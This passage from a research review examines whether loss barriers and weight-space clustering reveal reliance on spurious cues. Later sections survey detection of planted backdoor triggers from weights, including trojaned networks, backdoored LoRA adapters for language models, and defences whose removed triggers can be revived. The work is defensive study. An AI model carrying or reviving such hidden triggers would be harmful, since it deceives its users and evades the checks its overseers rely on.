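Few studies appear to have reused CBFT itself. The clearest case is in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of certain training examples without retraining from scratch. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tried to make image classifiers forget a set of atypical CIFAR-10 aeroplanes. Many methods brought accuracy on these images down to about 50%, the level of a network trained from scratch without them. Further training on only the other images brought accuracy back to nearly 100%, whereas the network trained from scratch stayed at 50%.

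Unlearned networks resisted this recovery better when they were far from the original in weight space and not linearly connected to it. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tested CBFT alongside other methods that push the weights away from the original. They report that networks unlearned with such methods resist recovery much better than those unlearned with methods that change only outputs or internal features. They also applied CBFT as a second stage after another unlearning method. Distance and lack of connectivity both predicted resistance, so the barrier may matter only because it tends to occur with distance. The study is not fully independent of the original work, since David Krueger is an author of both.

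*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examined backdoored networks after various defences had removed the hidden trigger. All of them had significant error barriers on the path to the original backdoored network, yet many were still vulnerable to attacks that revive the trigger. The vulnerable networks lay closer to the original along that path than a more robust network did. A barrier was therefore not enough to show that the trigger was permanently removed, and the distance the network had moved was more informative.

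Connectivity can also help remove a behaviour without forcing a barrier. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* found repaired networks on a path between two backdoored ones. When the path was trained on only 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, one VGG network on it was 63% accurate on clean images, and the trigger worked 2.5% of the time. Across several architectures and datasets, the method kept the attack's success rate low and kept clean accuracy higher than fine-tuning, training from scratch, pruning or adding random noise to the weights did. However, it requires two backdoored networks.

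## Can position in weight space reveal reliance on a spurious cue without out-of-distribution tests?

The barrier, which connectivity-based fine-tuning uses to change what a network relies on, might also help detect that reliance when no test set like HANS exists for the cue. For BERT on MNLI this works moderately well. A network's position among 100 others, computed only from ordinary examples, accounts for about 45% of the variation in HANS lexical-overlap accuracy. But the positions do not show which group of networks relies on the heuristic, and finding out takes at least a few out-of-distribution tests. Some detectors that read the weights directly find planted triggers almost perfectly, but mostly in networks that resemble the ones they were trained on.

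### The clusters as a detector

Juneja and colleagues gave each of the 100 MNLI networks a score to predict its HANS accuracy from the clusters. Spectral clustering on the convexity gaps places each network at a point w in a new space, where the two clusters have centres c₁ and c₂. The score is the network's distance to c₁ minus its distance to c₂, or ‖w − c₁‖ − ‖w − c₂‖.

A network 0.01 from the first centre and 0.03 from the second scores −0.02, which puts it well inside the first cluster. A network equally far from both centres scores zero.

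They then plotted HANS lexical-overlap accuracy against this score and fitted a straight line. The correlation had an absolute value of 0.674, and its sign depends only on which cluster comes first. They used the HANS scores only to fit the line, and did not test the line on networks outside the original 100.

One could also ignore the line and flag every network in the smaller cluster. All 12 of these networks score about 16% or less on HANS, so the rule raises no false alarms at that threshold, but it probably misses others that score as low. If the other 88 scores follow a bell curve with their reported average of 30% and standard deviation of 11 points, eight or nine of them also fall below 16%. The rule would then catch only about 60% of the networks that rely this heavily on word overlap.

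### Rival predictors

Juneja and colleagues repeated the clustering with other measures of the distance between two networks. They also tried sharpness, which needs no clustering. The last column gives the squared correlation.

| Predictor of HANS lexical-overlap accuracy | Size of correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity gap, training loss | 0.695 | 48% |
| Convexity gap, validation loss on 512 examples | 0.674 | 45% |
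| Area under the loss curve between two networks | 0.674 | 45% |
| Convexity gap, validation loss on 256 examples | 0.65 | 42% |
| Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the weights | 0.600 | 36% |
| Barrier height | 0.499 | 25% |
| Sharpness | 0.242 | 6% |

With 100 networks, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.77, so the order of the first five rows means little. The barrier does worse than the convexity gap, perhaps because it misses a rise that follows a dip. The area under the curve gave the same correlation as the gap but less distinct clusters.

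Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness by taking 8,192 steps uphill in the loss while keeping the weights within a tiny box around the trained network. Sharpness is the weakest predictor in the table and the only one that can be computed for a single network.

The training-loss result means the method needs no held-out examples. It would suit cases where all the available data contain the cue, because the clustering needs no examples in which the cue is missing or misleading.

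Euclidean distance is the most serious alternative to measuring the loss between networks because it takes almost no compute. For the paraphrase classifiers, it predicted PAWS scores better than the convexity gap did (correlations of 0.852 and 0.642, respectively). Juneja and colleagues suggest that basins may force networks apart and that the resulting distance may determine a network's strategy. If so, measuring the loss between networks would add little. But distance may not replace the loss barrier elsewhere, since Kwok and colleagues found almost no relation between the two in other fine-tuned language models.

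The cluster score may also reflect ordinary accuracy. It correlates with accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples at 0.737, which is higher than its correlation with HANS accuracy. On the paraphrase task, it correlates with ordinary accuracy at 0.859 and with PAWS accuracy at 0.642. These results support the earlier objection that the clusters mostly sort networks by quality. On MNLI, however, ordinary accuracy correlates with HANS lexical-overlap accuracy at less than 0.5, so the clusters add information about the heuristic. On CoLA, where the second cluster contained a single network, the cluster score's correlation with the out-of-distribution score was only 0.367.

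### What the clusters leave open

The clusters show which networks are alike, but not which cluster uses the cue. Cluster size doesn't reveal this either, because the smaller cluster was worse on MNLI but better on CoLA. Discarding the smaller cluster as faulty would have removed the best CoLA network.

At least one network of known behaviour is therefore necessary, and one may not be enough. Suppose we test a single MNLI network on HANS and it scores 12%. It could belong to the smaller cluster, but it could also be one of the eight or nine low scorers we would expect in the larger one from the bell curve. Then we would label the wrong cluster as heuristic. Testing several networks from each cluster makes this mistake unlikely. The method therefore reduces the number of networks that need testing, but it still requires the kind of test set it was supposed to replace.

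The convexity gap is measured between two networks, so it cannot give a position for a single network. Someone who downloads one classifier would have to train a set of similar ones to compare it with, which requires the original data and training procedure.

The method also cannot detect a spurious cue that every training run picks up, because the runs would form one cluster, just as they would if none had picked it up. This may be common, since Scimeca and colleagues found the same order of preference among cues across ten random starts. The clustering algorithm can hide the problem because it returns as many groups as the user requests. Juneja and colleagues split their RoBERTa networks into two groups this way, although the gaps between the networks showed no clear clusters.

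Network size also matters. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of BERT on MNLI and interpolated between the five best, five worst and five average networks on HANS. The smallest networks were all disconnected from one another and the largest were all connected, including the best with the worst, so the barrier separated the groups only at intermediate sizes. The lack of separation in the largest BERT matters less if its networks scored similarly on HANS.

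The comparisons also take a lot of computing. Comparing 100 networks with one another took 114 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), or about 83 seconds for each of the 4,950 pairs. Fine-tuning the 100 paraphrase classifiers took about 500 more GPU-hours. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of networks, so doubling the set would roughly quadruple the comparison time.

When an out-of-distribution test such as HANS exists, running it takes much less computation than calculating the gaps. The gap calculation runs nine mixtures of each pair of networks on 512 examples each, about 23 million examples in total. Testing the 100 networks on the 5,000 HANS sentence pairs where the lexical-overlap rule fails takes half a million examples.

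### Comparing a network with a known reference

A faster approach would compare a new network only with a few whose behaviour is known. At 83 seconds a pair, ten comparisons would take about 14 minutes. If Lubana and colleagues are right that networks without a linear connection between them use different mechanisms, a barrier between the new network and one known to use a cue would suggest that the new network works differently.

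A barrier between a new network and a reference network that relies on the cue may not mean that the new network ignores the cue, since barriers can also come from the order of units, the sample of training data or the optimiser. The reference would have to share all of these with the new network, so it could not be trained on altered data to make it rely on the cue. It would be safer to fine-tune many copies in the same way, test them on out-of-distribution examples, and keep those that use the cue as references.

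A low barrier is not conclusive either. A low barrier to networks in the smaller MNLI cluster would suggest a low HANS score, but a low barrier to those in the larger cluster would reveal little about the score, because scores vary so much within that cluster. No published study appears to have tried this comparison on new networks.

### Predicting properties from collections of networks

Another approach is to train a large collection of networks, often called a model zoo, record a property of each one, and train a second model to predict that property from the weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) used 320,000 weight snapshots from 16,000 image classifiers to train models that predict training settings, such as the dataset and the optimiser.

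A network's weights contain information about its training data, but the source of that data becomes harder to identify as the number of possible sources grows. *MLDS* (2021) trained classifiers on 1,000 example networks per source to identify which source had generated a network's training data. With five possible sources, they were right 87% to 100% of the time. With 100 sources, the best classifier was right 46% of the time and the worst 3%, compared with 1% for guessing.

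It is often unclear why such predictions work. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) looked for the weight statistics responsible and found no consistent signals. In one group of image classifiers, however, every network whose largest offset in the final layer was below 0.1 performed close to chance, and every other network did better.

Later work has extended the range of properties predicted from weights. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) lists the training dataset and the generalization error among the usual targets. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) uses a network's current weights to predict its final accuracy while it is still training. A similar method that predicted a network's final heuristic could help spot a bad strategy early, as Juneja and colleagues hoped.

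These studies predict accuracy or training settings, not which cue a network uses, and the collections of networks are not designed to test for this. Several collections listed in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) contain networks of only two to four layers and vary settings such as the learning rate, activation function and seed. According to *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025), most studies build their own collection, which makes their results hard to compare.

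For a planted cue, one could build a collection by training some networks on images with boxes and others on images without them. The predictor might then learn to detect which data a network was trained on rather than whether it relies on the box. For natural cues, somebody would have to label the networks, probably by testing them on images where the cue no longer predicts the class.

### Detecting planted triggers

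Backdoor detection is the most developed version of this idea. A trigger, like the planted box, is an artificial pattern that determines the network's answer. But a trigger appears in only some of the training examples, and a backdoored network usually works normally without it, whereas a natural spurious cue may run through the whole dataset.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treated every weight as a separate feature. They kept the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from poisoned networks one at a time, then trained a logistic regression on them. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned network a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results of their main version on networks from TrojAI, a US government programme:

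| Round | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | object detection | 0.96 |
| 11 | image recognition | 0.99 |
| 13 | object detection, with different data and triggers at test time | 0.52 |
| 14 | choosing actions in a simulated environment | 1.00 |
| 15 | question answering | 0.97 |
| 16 | choosing actions in a simulated environment | 0.89 |

The failure in round 13 matters most for spurious cues because that round tested the detector on networks unlike those in its training set. The best competing method scored 0.93 on that round by trying to reconstruct the trigger.

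Obvious features of the weights did not work. Their average size gave 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, although a network that must react strongly to a small trigger might be expected to have larger weights. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately reached 64%.

In networks trained from random weights, the order of units causes the same problem here as for barriers. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the weights within each layer, so that (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.5), for example, both become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). For image transformers trained from scratch on traffic signs, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For residual networks fine-tuned from a common pre-trained model, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because their units were already in matching order, which sorting discarded.

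For fine-tuned networks, subtracting the weights of the shared starting model raised the AUC on question answering from 0.90 to 0.97. This method also uses a reference model, but it is the starting model rather than one with a known cue.

The detector can transfer between triggers to some extent. Huster and colleagues trained it on networks with one type of trigger and tested it on networks with another. Both sets of networks had the same architecture and were trained from scratch to classify clothing. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it.

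The method needs roughly 50 labelled networks for each architecture. In round 9, which had only about 23 for each combination of architecture and task, many detectors did poorly. Adding more labelled networks raised the average AUC to 0.77. On the hardest task, triggers were easier to find in smaller language models than in RoBERTa. This supports an earlier conjecture that triggers are harder to detect in networks with spare capacity, which would make the method less useful for very large models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) likewise finds that a backdoor's traces depend on the task and the architecture.

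### Triggers in adapters

People often share fine-tuned language models as adapters, which are small and therefore convenient to inspect. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used five numbers to describe the change an adapter makes to each of four weight matrices in one attention layer. One of these numbers is the share of the change's strength that lies in its strongest direction. This share is 0.8 for a change with strengths of 8, 1 and 1 in three directions, and 0.4 for one with strengths of 4, 3 and 3. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in one direction, because it teaches the model one simple link from a trigger to a response.

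A logistic regression on these 20 numbers correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three language models with two to three billion weights. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, so screening 10,000 clean adapters might produce 600 false alarms.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each language model, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The test adapters had the same two triggers as the training ones, and the clean test adapters came from datasets that the detector had already seen. The most informative statistic differed between the three models, and on some statistics poisoned adapters scored higher than clean ones in one model and lower in another. A detector trained on one model may therefore fail on another. The study also assumed that attackers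 would not adapt to the detector.

Classifiers transfer better when they are trained on a larger and more varied collection of adapters. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters covering several attacks, base models and fine-tuning methods. Its classifier detected backdoors with 99% accuracy in adapters for classification tasks and 100% in adapters for text generation. Sun, Cong and colleagues report that it also recognised attacks, fine-tuning methods and adapter sizes absent from its training set, and that it withstood five attempts to disguise the weights. The classifier still needs labelled adapters for training, but not for every kind of attack.

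For image classifiers, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports over 97% accuracy in detecting backdoored networks, using only the weights of the final layer and about a millisecond per network. These results show that weights can reveal a planted trigger with little computation. But an attacker introduced the difference between the clean and poisoned networks, while the BERT networks learned their heuristics from the same training set.

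### Reading a cue from a single classifier

Some methods need only one network, but they need another way to interpret its weights. The simplest is to train an output layer to predict the suspected cue and compare its weights with those for the main task. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) did this with fetal ultrasound scans, where the main task was to identify the view and the suspected cue was the scanner. When the researchers made the scanner predictive of the view in the training data, the two sets of weights became more similar. This method requires scanner labels for the images and does not show whether the network uses the scanner to predict the view or the reverse.

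*Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned language model and extracts the directions in which they changed most. The method needs the base model but no labels. The directions can be used to monitor or steer the model, but deciding that one of them represents a spurious cue would take further evidence.

BEE, presented in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to answering this section's question. It is designed to name spurious cues even when they match the class in every example in the data. It uses a pre-trained model that represents images and words as vectors in the same space. In a final layer, each class's initial weights are the vector for its name. Training then moves these weights towards whatever helps to predict the class.

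To find the cues, BEE takes a list of concepts, removes those related to any class, and scores each remaining concept c for each class k:

score = w_k · M(c) − min over k′ of w_k′ · M(c),

where w_k are the trained weights for class k and M(c) is the concept's vector. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck" and 0.05 to the least similar class, its score is 0.25. A concept with a similarity of about 0.30 to every class scores close to zero. The highest-scoring concepts for each class are its suspected cues.

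For a classifier trained on ImageNet, BEE flagged "firemen" as a possible spurious cue for the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 images of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the peafowl in 100% of the first set but only 5.3% of the second. It labelled 93.4% of the images with firemen "fire truck". BEE found the cue without counterexamples, but measuring how much the classifier relied on it required new images showing firemen without a fire truck.

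BEE could also tell apart two classifiers that differ only in their final layer, which a barrier cannot do. But it needs class names, a shared space for images and words, and a list of concepts, which Păduraru and colleagues took from automatic captions of the training images. The list will not include a cue that no caption mentions, such as the position of a small box.
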